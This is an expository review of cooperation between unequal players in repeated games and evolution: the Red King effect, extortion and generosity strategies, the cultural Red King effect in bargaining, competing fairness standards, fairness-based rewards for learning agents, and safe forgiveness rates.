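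In Talley's 1974 experiments, full information raised cooperation in equal games and lowered it in unequal ones, which suggests that the effect of information depends on whether the payoffs are equal. Beckenkamp and colleagues, who report the direction of these effects but not the cooperation rates, attribute the lower cooperation in the unequal games to the low-paid players. Their own results fit this pattern, but all of their participants knew all the payoffs, so the experiment cannot show that this knowledge caused the difference.

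Nishi, Shirado and colleagues did vary information in a later study, *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*. They placed 1,462 people in networks of about 17. In each of ten rounds, participants could pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100. Everyone faced the same costs and benefits, but some groups began with unequal wealth, and in some groups people could see how rich their neighbours were. Visible wealth lowered cooperation by 21 percentage points, whether or not the group had started out equal.

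Comparison with others can therefore harm cooperation even when the game treats everyone alike. When wealth was visible, people who were richer than their neighbours cooperated less than poorer ones if wealth had been very unequal from the start, but more than poorer ones if everyone had started with the same amount.

Revealing who gains most can also encourage those people to contribute. Fellner-Röhling, Kröger and Seki, in *Public good production in heterogeneous groups*, found that members whose contributions brought higher returns contributed more when others could identify them. *Inequality and fairness with heterogeneous endowments* reports that visible endowments helped the most disadvantaged players in a network game. Talley's result is one of several possible effects of revealing inequality. None of these experiments tests what happens when only one of two partners knows the payoffs.

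### When the better-informed player gains by disclosure

In the garage example, A gains by letting B inspect its work only if B would otherwise defect. If B expects A to defect and so defects too, both earn 0, whereas both can earn 20 if B can see A's moves. But if B already trusts A and always cooperates, A could earn 30 by defecting unseen, which is 10 more than it would earn under inspection. A also has to commit to future inspections, because a single honest report does not remove the temptation to defect in the next round.

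A player who reciprocates can also gain by making its strategy known. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* describes an experiment in which people played against a computer that copied their moves only some of the time. Those who knew more about its strategy cooperated more, even when they would have earned more by defecting. An extortioner has less to gain from revealing its strategy, since a partner who understands it may hold out for better terms.

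Disclosing payoffs is riskier. A player who earns the same as the partner can expect disclosure to help, but one who earns more may provoke the reaction Talley observed. A player with a high cost of cooperating would gain by proving it if the partner then accepted less in return. But a player with a low cost would also gain by claiming a high one, so the partner has little reason to believe the claim without evidence.

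An informed player may also have an incentive to lie about the environment, to get others to contribute even when conditions are bad. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, each participant received a private signal about the value of a public good and could send messages to two others. The messages were largely truthful despite this incentive, and they strongly influenced contributions. Many people contributed if at least two of the three signals were favourable, even when the unfavourable one was their own.

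Every player in that experiment had private information, so it is only indirect evidence about a single informed player. In a repeated game, such a player has a further reason to be honest if the others eventually learn the true conditions and can stop believing a player who has lied. If they never do, a selfish player has no more reason to report honestly than an unobserved player has to cooperate.

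## Unequal speed of adaptation

Two partners with the same information may still react to it at different speeds. A wholesaler might revise its terms once a year, while the shops it supplies adjust their orders every week. Speed helps in a contest between species, because a prey species that adapts slowly loses ground to its predators. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

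Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species benefit from each other, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to end up with the larger share of the benefits. They named this the Red King effect.

### Two stable outcomes

Their game is a snowdrift game between two populations. Each member of a species is either generous or selfish, and every encounter pairs one individual from each species. In the table, species 1's payoff comes first.

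| | Species 2 generous | Species 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Species 1 selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. The selfish side would lose 0.5 by becoming generous, and the generous side would lose 1 by becoming selfish. Both species do better in either outcome than when both are selfish, but each does better as the selfish one, which earns 2.

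The outcome they reach depends on how generous each species is at the start. If a share y of species 2 is generous, a generous member of species 1 earns 1.5y + (1 − y) on average, and a selfish one earns 2y. Selfishness therefore earns more when y is above 2/3, and generosity earns more when it is below. Species 2 responds to species 1 in the same way, so there are four possible starting situations, with each species' generous share either above or below 2/3.

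| Share of generous individuals at the start | What happens next | Who tends to end up selfish | Proportion of all starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 in species 1, below 2/3 in species 2 | Species 1 becomes more generous, species 2 more selfish | Species 2 | 2/9 |
| Below 2/3 in species 1, above 2/3 in species 2 | Species 1 becomes more selfish, species 2 more generous | Species 1 | 2/9 |
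| Below 2/3 in both | Both become more generous | The slower species | 4/9 |
| Above 2/3 in both | Both become more selfish | The faster species | 1/9 |

Speed matters only in the last two situations. When both species are becoming more generous, the faster one usually passes two thirds first. Selfishness then pays better for the slower species, which turns back and gets the larger payoff. When both are becoming more selfish, the faster species usually drops below two thirds first, and the slower one turns back towards generosity and gets the smaller payoff. The slower species has the advantage overall because the first case arises from four times as many starting points as the second.

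The starting points that lead to a given outcome are its basin of attraction. When both species evolve at the same speed, the boundary between the two basins is a straight diagonal, and the species that starts out less generous ends up selfish. When one species evolves more slowly, the boundary bends. Suppose 10 percent of one species are generous at the start. At equal speeds, the other species gets the larger payoff only if fewer than 10 percent of its members start out generous. If the other species evolves eight times more slowly, that threshold rises to 43 percent.

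Under the replicator equation, when one species adapts eight times faster than the other, the slower species gets the better outcome from about 60 percent of starting points. This share cannot exceed two thirds, however large the difference in speed, because the faster species still wins when most members of the slower species start out generous.

### Slowness as a commitment

Thomas Schelling described a similar advantage in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Bergstrom and Lachmann argue that slow evolution similarly keeps a species from changing its behaviour quickly, which lets it commit to threats. This works without foresight, provided the species remains selfish long enough for generosity to spread among its partners.

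Bergstrom illustrates the mechanism with ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary secretion (*In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand*, University of Washington, 2002). If some ants evolve to look for food elsewhere when the caterpillars offer little, the caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants keep coming even when offered little, they eventually evolve to accept less. In either case, the species that is slower to give way gets better terms.

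Adapting slowly helps only if the other side starts by becoming more generous, which depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from mutual generosity were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the tipping point would fall from two thirds to 40 percent. More starting points would then lead to a race towards selfishness than to a race towards generosity, and the faster species would have the advantage.

Larger groups can have the same effect. In one version of the game in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, 20 individuals interact, and one generous individual is enough to produce the benefit for everyone. Generosity is then advantageous only while fewer than about 6 percent of the other species are generous. Nearly every starting point leads to a race towards selfishness, so the faster species almost always gets the larger payoff. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and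 the Red King effects in mutualisms* that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one side to the other.

The two speeds are inputs to the models, which do not predict that partners will evolve slowly. Bergstrom doubted that natural selection would favour slow evolution, because what benefits a species may not benefit the individuals within it. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* (Rubin and Moreau, 2016) compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on a plant partner with those of four close relatives that do not. The genomes of the plant-dependent species had changed faster.

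### Extortion by the slower population

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population that adapts slowly can gain even more, because its slowness makes extortion last. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) studied the indefinitely repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

The first model was a single population in which extortioners with a factor of 2 competed with tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, unconditional cooperation and constant defection. Extortion was never the most common strategy, since two extortioners earn nothing from each other. But it helped cooperation get started. An extortioner among defectors earns exactly what they do, so extortion can become common by chance, after which win-stay-lose-shift can take over. When players could use any strategy based on the last round, extortion did well only in populations of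 about ten or fewer.

With two populations, extortioners meet only members of the other one, so they no longer reduce one another's payoffs. But an extortioner with a factor of 2 cooperates five sevenths as often as its partner, and if the partner always cooperates, it earns about 2.3 per round, while constant defection would earn 3. If extortioners adapt quickly, they switch to defection, their partners stop cooperating, and both sides earn nothing.

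To test whether slowness prevents this collapse, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own population of 20 symbionts (organisms living in or on the host). Every individual began as an unconditional cooperator. Successful individuals had more offspring, and mutations slightly changed how likely an offspring was to cooperate after each possible outcome of a round. The simulations ran for 2,000 host generations.

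When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both moved towards constant defection. When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they first gained by cooperating less. The hosts then evolved extortion, and the symbionts returned to cooperation. The hosts ended up earning more than the 2 per round they would have earned under full cooperation, and over ten times as much as the symbionts.

By the formula for the extortion factor, a tenfold advantage means the hosts returned only about 42 percent of the symbionts' cooperation. One side's slow adaptation therefore made cooperation possible and gave that side almost all of the gains.

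Extortion works for hosts that evolve more slowly than their symbionts because the symbionts have many generations to adjust before the hosts reproduce. A host that always defects soon has symbionts that also defect, while an extortionate host has symbionts that cooperate. Selection among hosts therefore favours the strategy that leads symbionts to respond in the way most profitable to the host, even though defection would earn more against symbionts that had not yet adjusted.

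The structure of the populations probably matters as much as the speeds. A symbiont's offspring stay with the same host, so a host that defects mostly harms its own future. If all hosts shared one pool of symbionts, a single defecting host could exploit the cooperation the others had encouraged. The published figures come from one typical run at each speed, so they show that slow populations can evolve extortion, but not how often they do.

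### Short-run and long-run advantages

A population may adapt more slowly because its members live longer, mutate less often, are fewer in number or respond less strongly to differences in payoff. Bergstrom and Lachmann represented all these factors with a single rate. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) separated them and added chance and mutation to the model.

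They used the same game but varied the payoff from mutual generosity, k, which was 1.5 in the table above. The populations normally had 50 members each. In each comparison, they differed in only one respect, such as one having generations ten times as long or selection a tenth as strong. The table shows how being slower affected a population's chance of ending up with the larger payoff.

| Reason for being slower | k = 1.5, after 50 generations | k = 1.5, after 50,000 generations | k = 0.5, after 50 generations | k = 0.5, after 50,000 generations |
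|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer generations | Advantage | Little or no effect | Handicap | Little or no effect |
| Lower mutation rate | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Weaker selection | Advantage | Handicap | Handicap | Advantage |
| Smaller population | Advantage | Handicap | Handicap | Advantage |

The short-run results agree with Bergstrom and Lachmann's. Adapting more slowly helps if k is above 1 and hurts if k is below 1, and the effect is largest when the slower adaptation comes from weaker selection. In the long run, these effects disappear or reverse.

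The reversal occurs because mutation and chance occasionally move the populations from one stable outcome to the other. For this to happen, one species must first change in a way that lowers its own payoff. At k = 1.5, this is easier for the selfish species, whose members lose only 0.5 by becoming generous, whereas members of the generous species would lose 1 by becoming selfish. A population under weak selection is more likely to make such a change, so it loses its favoured position more often than a population under strong selection does.

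At k = 0.5, the selfish species would lose 1.5 by becoming generous, while the generous species would lose only 1 by becoming selfish, so the generous species usually changes first. Weak selection now helps a population by making it easier to leave its less favorable position. The pattern switches at k = 1/(1 + s), slightly below k = 1, where s is the strength of selection.

When mutations are rare, differences in mutation rate and generation time have no net effect on how long the two populations spend in each stable outcome. The population that produces more mutants more often moves the pair both into and out of a stable outcome. Veller and Hayward had already found the same for unequal mutation rates in a similar coordination game.

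Small differences in selection strength can have large long-run effects. With 100 members in each population and k = 1.5, increasing one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 raised the ratio of time spent in its preferred outcome to time spent in the other stable outcome by 35 percent. At k = 0.8, the same change lowered this ratio by 30 percent.

In the simulations with 50 members in each population, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. This time grows exponentially with population size and the strength of selection, so large populations under strong selection may never reach the long run in practice. They settle into one outcome and stay there, as in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. In purely antagonistic games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Veller and colleagues found no such reversal, and faster evolution never hurt the faster side.

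### Minorities and bargaining conventions

Human groups can also adapt at different speeds because they differ in size. If 10 members of a minority and 90 members of a majority meet at random, a minority member deals with the majority in 91 percent of encounters, while a majority member deals with the minority in only 10 percent. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority about nine times as fast as the majority learns to deal with the minority. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that this difference can lead to conventions that disadvantage the minority, even without prejudice or any intrinsic difference between the groups. He called this the cultural Red King effect.

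In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) tested the idea with simulated individuals who divide 10 units in a Nash demand game. Each player demands 5, a smaller amount L or a larger amount 10 − L, and both get 0 if their demands total more than 10. As in LaCroix and O'Connor's example, players learn from the last few demands they faced, but they remember each group's demands separately. Most simulations had a population of 20, with 50 to 90 percent in the majority.

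When L was 3, 4 or 4.5, the larger the majority, the more likely it was to end up with the larger share. At L = 4.5, the majority was nearly certain to do so for some group sizes. When L was 1 or 2, the minority was more likely to gain than to lose, but the effect was weaker because most groups settled on an equal split.

The outcome depends on which demands earn the highest average payoff at the start, before any convention exists. If partners choose among the three demands at random, a low demand always succeeds, a demand for 5 succeeds two times in three, and a high demand one time in three. The table gives the average payoffs.

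| Low demand (L) | Payoff from demanding L | Payoff from demanding 5 | Payoff from demanding 10 − L | Group with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Majority |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Majority |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Minority |

When a low demand yields a higher payoff than a high one, the minority learns to ask for little before the majority has learned much about the minority. The majority then finds that high demands succeed. When a high demand yields a higher payoff, learning quickly helps the minority claim more. The minority also had a small advantage with nine possible demands, from 1 to 9.

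O'Connor then added features that she considers realistic, and each made things worse for the minority:

- Risk aversion. If the first few units matter more to people than later ones, a small but certain share becomes more attractive. In the simulations, this turned the minority's advantage at L = 2 into a disadvantage. Surveys suggest that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, so poor minorities may lose the most.
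- Suspicion of strangers. Some players made a high demand when they first met someone from the other group. With a majority of 90 percent and L = 3, the majority's chance of getting the larger share rose from 20 percent to about 85 percent as this became more common.
- Existing discrimination. If people already expect the majority to get more, a minority that adapts quickly learns to comply before the majority has any reason to change.

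Risk-seeking minorities would tend to gain instead. The effect also depends on the learning rule. O'Connor notes that it disappears under myopic best response, a standard rule in which the size of a strategy's payoff does not affect how fast it spreads. Both groups then adapt at the same rate, whatever their size.

Memory and social connections can have the same effect as group size. O'Connor describes a bargaining model by Peyton Young in which the group with the shorter memory ends up with less, because a few unusual demands can change its members' behaviour. Edoardo Gallo found the same for groups with fewer connections, both in a model and in an experiment. A longer memory helps in these bargaining models because it makes people slower to give way, whereas in Schmid and colleagues' simulations it was a handicap because it slowed the search for a good strategy.

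Direct evidence on group size is limited. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested the hypothesis with 112 participants in 14 trials. As predicted, minority members ended up with fewer resources than majority members. The trials averaged eight people each, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in small groups, but not how much it contributes to inequality in whole societies, where wealth, law and prejudice also matter.

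The models predict who gets more, but not who should get more. In the snowdrift game, both species have the same abilities and face the same payoffs, yet the one that earns 2 leaves the entire cost to its partner. In the bargaining models, members of the majority get more even though they contribute no more and need no more than members of the minority. A convention can therefore be unfair even if it is stable and arose without ill will. In the Nautilus interview *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules as one of the best ways to deal with such inequities.

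## What counts as a fair return between unequal players

An explicit rule for sharing gains must specify what each side owes the other. "Return what you received" is clear enough between equals, because helping requires the same sacrifice from either player and brings either the same benefit. Between unequal players, it can mean at least four things: returning the same act, giving the same share of one's means, equalising payoffs, or sharing gains in proportion to what each player would get from full cooperation. Aristotle doubted that justice is simply exact repayment and favoured a proportionate return.

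Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, study a donation game in which these meanings lead to different outcomes. X pays 1 to give Y 3, and Y pays 1 to give X 2, so X is the stronger player. If X cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds and Y in a fraction y, X earns 2y − x per round on average and Y earns 3x − y. For each standard, the table shows the outcome that meets it with the highest total payoff. The second row is for a case in which X has twice Y's means.

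| Standard | X cooperates | Y cooperates | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same act | Always | Always | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Same share of means | Always | Half the time | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal payoffs | Three quarters of the time | Always | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Gains in proportion to full cooperation | Always | Always | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Y earns more than X when both always cooperate, so X has to withhold help in some rounds to make their payoffs equal. As with extortion, Y loses more than X saves each time, and withholding help in a quarter of the rounds lowers their combined payoff by an average of 0.5 per round. If Y could instead pay X 0.5 per round in money, both would earn 1.5 and their combined payoff would not fall. A player who wants equal payoffs without this loss should look for such a transfer before withholding help.

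In any donation game of this kind, returning the same act and keeping gains proportional lead to the same outcome. For example, if both players cooperate in half of the rounds, each gets half of what full cooperation would give them.

In other games, equal payoffs can be the efficient choice, but they mean unequal gains when players start with different amounts. In the linear public goods game where Wang, Hilbe and Zhang made only the endowments unequal, full contributions equalise payoffs, but the poorer player gains eleven times as much as the richer one. If both give 12 coins instead, each gains 7.2, but their total gain is half what full contributions produce.

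The word "equality" is ambiguous. Dimou and McAvoy use it for equal payoffs, whereas *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* uses it for equal contributions and calls contributions in proportion to endowments "equity".

People also tend to prefer the standard that suits their position. In *Income Inequality and Self-Serving Belief in Burden-Sharing*, Zhou and Wang (2025) asked 550 people to set contributions for an imaginary group in which two members had 40 tokens and two had 20. Compared with neutral participants, those who imagined having 40 tokens rated giving equal amounts as fairer and having the rich give a larger fraction as less fair. They also asked the rich members for about three tokens less. Imagining having 20 tokens did not significantly change the ratings.

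No money depended on these answers. In a second experiment, with 184 participants, some learned how their real income ranked, and a greater willingness to reciprocate offset the bias. Still, a rich player's sense of fairness may be a poor guide, and disagreement about the standard can itself leave players worse off, as in the threshold games of Wang and colleagues.

### What one player can enforce

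A player can enforce a standard alone if the average payoffs meet it whatever the other player does. Dimou and McAvoy ask which standards a player can enforce this way. Extortion is one example, and the same mathematics applies to fairer aims.

To see whether X can enforce equal payoffs, consider the gap between Y's payoff and X's. When X cooperates, X loses 1 and Y gains 3, which moves the gap by 4 in Y's favour. When Y cooperates, Y loses 1 and X gains 2, which moves it by 3 in X's favour. The game is additive, meaning that each player's move shifts the gap by a fixed amount whatever the other does. For additive games, Dimou and McAvoy prove that the lowest continuation probability at which a player can enforce such a relation is

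w = (largest shift the other player can cause) / (largest shift the enforcing player can cause).

This is 3/4 for X and 4/3 for Y, but Y's value is impossible because w cannot exceed 1. If X always cooperates, Y earns 1 more than X even when Y cooperates in every round, so Y cannot equalize their payoffs.

X can enforce equality by defecting in the first round, always answering defection with defection, and answering cooperation with cooperation with probability 0.75/w. Dividing by w makes up for the chance that the game ends before X can respond. X always returns cooperation at w = 0.75 and returns it 83 percent of the time at w = 0.9. Y's average payoff is 1.25 times the fraction of rounds in which Y cooperates, so a self-interested Y does best by always cooperating.

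The strategy does not allow forgiveness after a defection, because any help Y has not earned would put Y ahead. It also closely resembles extortion. Between equal players with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who returned three quarters of the partner's cooperation would earn 2.25 and leave the partner 1.25. An observer who counts only acts of help cannot tell whether a player is exploiting the partner or evening out their payoffs.

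#### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness requires Y to gain twice as much as X, as under full cooperation. The relevant quantity is now twice X's payoff minus Y's payoff. X's cooperation lowers it by 2 + 3 = 5, and Y's raises it by 4 + 1 = 5. The formula gives w = 1, so X can enforce proportional fairness only in the limit of endless play, as Dimou and McAvoy report. X has to reciprocate each of Y's acts in full, and a game that can end may do so before X responds.

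The same problem arises between equals. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that, in endlessly repeated symmetric games, tit-for-tat equalises the two players' expected payoffs exactly when the game is a potential game. In a potential game, a single function gives the change in any player's payoff when only that player switches moves. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, but Dimou and McAvoy prove that tit-for-tat cannot guarantee equal payoffs there if the game may end. Inequality can thus make equal payoffs easier to enforce, though in this donation game only for the stronger player.

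The limit on proportional fairness matters less in practice than it may seem. If X plays tit-for-tat, X cooperates at most once more than Y, however long the game lasts. At w = 0.9, when the players meet ten times on average, the worst outcome for X is one unreturned act of help. Full cooperation also doesn't require either player to control the other's payoff. Under the earlier rule, which divides a player's cost by the benefit received, reciprocity is worthwhile for X if w exceeds 1/2 and for Y if w exceeds 1/3.

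A stronger player who wants to be fair without wasting joint gains can therefore use tit-for-tat and accept a small risk of being exploited. X then earns half as much as Y. X can instead enforce equality, which gives X 0.25 more per round and Y 0.75 less.

These results assume that X sees every move. They concern expected payoffs, so a single encounter can turn out unevenly. Dimou and McAvoy show that in additive games, a longer memory would not let X enforce anything more than X can by responding only to the other player's last move.

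### Replacing equality with fairness in learning agents

Aiming for equal payoffs can do more damage when players can harm one another. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fairness over Equality* using reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The agents move around a small grid, so cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move.

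Earlier researchers had encouraged cooperation by adding a concern for equality to each agent's reward. One method, inequity aversion, compares a running total of each agent's recent rewards and calculates

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead).

Here α and β set the strength of the two penalties, and α is unrelated to power asymmetry. A second method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own rewards and the others' average departs from a target. In these experiments, the target was equality.

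Both methods work on the assumption that a difference in rewards reflects a difference in cooperation. Demir and colleagues give an example in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, they serve five and three years. The prisoner with the earlier conviction looks worse off, despite having just exploited the other. Demir and colleagues therefore measure each outcome against the player's own range:

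(recent reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

If each prisoner's score runs from 0 for their longest possible sentence to 1 for their shortest, the exploiter scores 1 and the exploited prisoner scores 0. When both cooperate, each scores 0.67.

Each agent also received its own weight for the fairness penalties, so that advantaged agents could face a stricter standard. Agents no longer needed to know everyone's rewards at all times. They updated their estimates of another agent's rewards when that agent was in view and shared what they knew about the rest.

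#### The experiments

Demir and colleagues used two environments. Each had one version with unequal rewards and another in which actions had unequal effects. They ran ten trials of each method.

In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Normally, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the version with unequal rewards, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, and they lost 3 and 1 respectively when a coin of their colour was taken. Agents with no concern for equality took every coin they could, and their average return fell to about zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the high-reward agent still struggled to cooperate. With the three changes, both agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and learned this faster.

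In the game Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if enough nearby apples remain. Agents can zap one another, which removes the target for 25 steps. When five agents earned 1.5 per apple and the other five earned 0.5, inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents zapped mainly the high-reward ones, because this narrowed the gap. The revised methods removed this pattern and led to more cooperation.

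Results were similar when the agents' actions differed in their effects. In one version of Harvest, five agents could zap over a wider area. Inequity aversion made these agents and the standard agents behave more differently from each other, while the revised method largely removed the difference. In the corresponding version of Coins, taking the other agent's coin changed which coins appeared for the next 25 steps, and the revised methods again produced cooperation faster.

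The experiments suggest that a player who wants to avoid waste should not treat every gap in payoffs as a wrong to correct. They provide less evidence about which alternative is best, because Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together and chose the weights by hand. In Coins, the revised inequity-aversion method gave the high-reward agent a weight of 12 and the low-reward agent a weight of 4. The stricter standard therefore applied to the better-paid agent, even though the low-reward agent was the stronger player, since it could do more damage by taking a coin.

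Measuring payoffs against each player's own range can also waste some of the total payoff. In Dimou and McAvoy's game, X's payoff in a single round lies between −1 and 2 and Y's between −1 and 3. Full cooperation puts X at 0.67 of the way up its range and Y at 0.75. If Y always cooperates, these positions are equal only when X cooperates 92 percent of the time, which lowers the total from 3 to about 2.85. This wastes much less than requiring equal payoffs, but proportional fairness wastes nothing. A range based on past rewards has another weakness, because a player who has had only poor outcomes can score highly after a small improvement.

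### Contributions that vary over time

Players can also be fair over a whole relationship without matching each other in every round. In the linear public goods games of Hübner and colleagues, total payoffs depend only on total contributions, but their timing affects whether players have a reason to continue.

For the pair with productivities of 1.5 and 1.1, equal contributions give equal gains. The table shows four sustainable arrangements at w = 0.9, listing the more productive player first.

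| Contributions per round | Gains per round | Total gain per coin contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.300 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 and 5.05 | 0.28 and 5.23 | 0.366 |
| 10 and 5.05, but 10 and 0 in the first round | 0 and 5.45 | 0.375 |

The most efficient arrangement leaves the more productive player with nothing. Making the gains equal reduces the total gain relatively little. Moving from 7 and 5 coins to 6 each lowers it from 4 to 3.6.

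Timing helps a fair-minded pair more when the relationship is likely to be short. If both players contribute the same constant amount, the less productive one gains by stopping unless w is at least 0.6. Hübner and colleagues prove that the players' total contributions can be equal whenever any cooperation is sustainable, which for this pair means whenever w is at least 0.522.

At w = 0.55, for example, the less productive player could give 10 coins in every round while the more productive one gives 8 in the first round and about 11.6 in each later round. Each then expects to contribute about 22 coins over the encounter. The promise of larger contributions later gives the less productive player a reason to continue. The arrangement is fair only on average, because the less productive player has given more if the game ends after one round.

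When players have fixed endowments and cannot save, varying their contributions leaves some coins unused, so it never raises the highest total payoff a group can sustain. Hübner and colleagues therefore also let players save coins for later rounds. In this version, the game is certain to continue, and w measures how much players value the next round compared with the current one. Savings earn just enough interest to make up for the delay.

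Savings raise the highest total the players can sustain whenever they cannot sustain full contributions without savings. If a planner can also choose the endowments, savings raise the best total for this pair from 1.366 to 1.375 times what the players would have without contributing. The more productive player again gains nothing at this best total, so the players would have to accept a slightly lower total to share the gains.

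## Whether the stronger player should be more forgiving

A player who enforces equal payoffs never forgives a defection, which lowers both players' payoffs when they make mistakes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, each averages 1 per round instead of 2. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough game, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare mistakes are.

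*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse with even the slightest noise, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this without inviting exploitation. The best-known strategy of this kind, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation and also cooperates after a defection with probability g, the forgiveness rate.

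*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied a strategy called Forgiver, which defects once after a defection and then offers cooperation again, whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Players took turns and made the wrong move 5 percent of the time. Over 100 rounds with b = 3 and c = 1, two Forgivers earned about 175 each and two tit-for-tat players about 105. Against a constant defector, Forgiver lost 36, while tit-for-tat gained 5 because of the defector's mistakes.

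### How much forgiveness is safe between equals

Forgiveness is safe as long as the partner does not gain by defecting. A partner who defects once saves c. If there is another round, a generous tit-for-tat player then withholds help worth b with probability 1 − g. The defection therefore costs the partner w(1 − g)b on average, and it does not pay if

g ≤ 1 − c/(wb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a player can forgive up to 63 percent of defections. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (Sadhukhan, Shukla and Chakraborty, 2021) has payoff equations that give the same limit for pairs when b is the benefit to the partner and c is the net cost to the giver.

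For other prisoner's dilemmas, the classic limit in a very long game is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

T is the payoff to a lone defector, R to each of two cooperators, P to each of two defectors, and S to a player who cooperates alone. The first expression is the highest rate of forgiveness at which a single defection is unprofitable, and the second is the highest at which constant defection is unprofitable. With the common payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two limits are one third and one half, so a player can forgive up to one defection in three. In the donation game, both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b.

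Staying below the limit is wiser than reaching it, because at the limit the partner earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to cooperate. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, tested strategies that leave a partner indifferent in this way. They used a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative move and exposed each strategy to 100,000 random rivals. Rivals replaced these strategies more often than they replaced any other kind of equilibrium strategy.

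People also seem to notice how much a partner forgives. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* tested 41 participants with two computer programs that partly reciprocated. Cooperating was the better reply to one program and defecting was the better reply to the other. As predicted, cooperation rates were higher with the program that rewarded cooperation.

#### Generosity in evolving populations

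Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, which made generous tit-for-tat famous, began with 99 randomly chosen strategies that responded only to the partner's last move. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) recounts that the strategy closest to constant defection at first seemed about to eliminate all the others. A strategy close to tit-for-tat then spread, and generous tit-for-tat finally replaced it. Forgiving players therefore needed stricter ones to clear away the defectors first. Sigmund told *Discover* that he did not want to suggest that such generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

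Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined a wider class of generous strategies. They are the counterpart of extortion, and enforce the relation

(b − c) − partner's payoff = χ × ((b − c) − own payoff),

where χ now lies between 0 and 1. If both players always cooperate, each earns b − c. If the partner defects, both earn less, but the generous player loses more.

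Generous strategies did well in all but very small populations, even though they never outscore a defecting partner. In simulations with b = 3 and c = 1, large populations spent over 100 times as long near the most stable generous strategies as expected by chance. Generous players earn the full b − c from one another, which makes up for what they lose to defectors.

Stewart and Plotkin stress that the successful strategies were not too generous. When selection is weak, a generous strategy in a population of N players resists every rival only if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is close to one half in a large population. At one half, generous tit-for-tat forgives a fraction (b − c)/(2b + c) of defections, and it can forgive no more than that and still resist every rival. With b = 3 and c = 1, this limit is 29 percent. In an endless game, a partner begins to gain by defecting when the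 forgiveness rate reaches 67 percent.

### The limits between unequal players

All of these results concern equal players. A calculation from the standard model extends the limit to unequal ones. A partner who defects still saves its own cost and risks losing the benefit it receives, so the limit becomes

g ≤ 1 − c/(w × benefit the partner receives).

The table uses the earlier example of unequal power, with b = 1, c = 0.4, α = 0.5 and w = 0.9.

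| Player who forgives | Benefit the partner receives | Highest safe forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 1.5 | 70% |
| Either of two equals | 1.0 | 56% |
| Weaker player | 0.5 | 11% |

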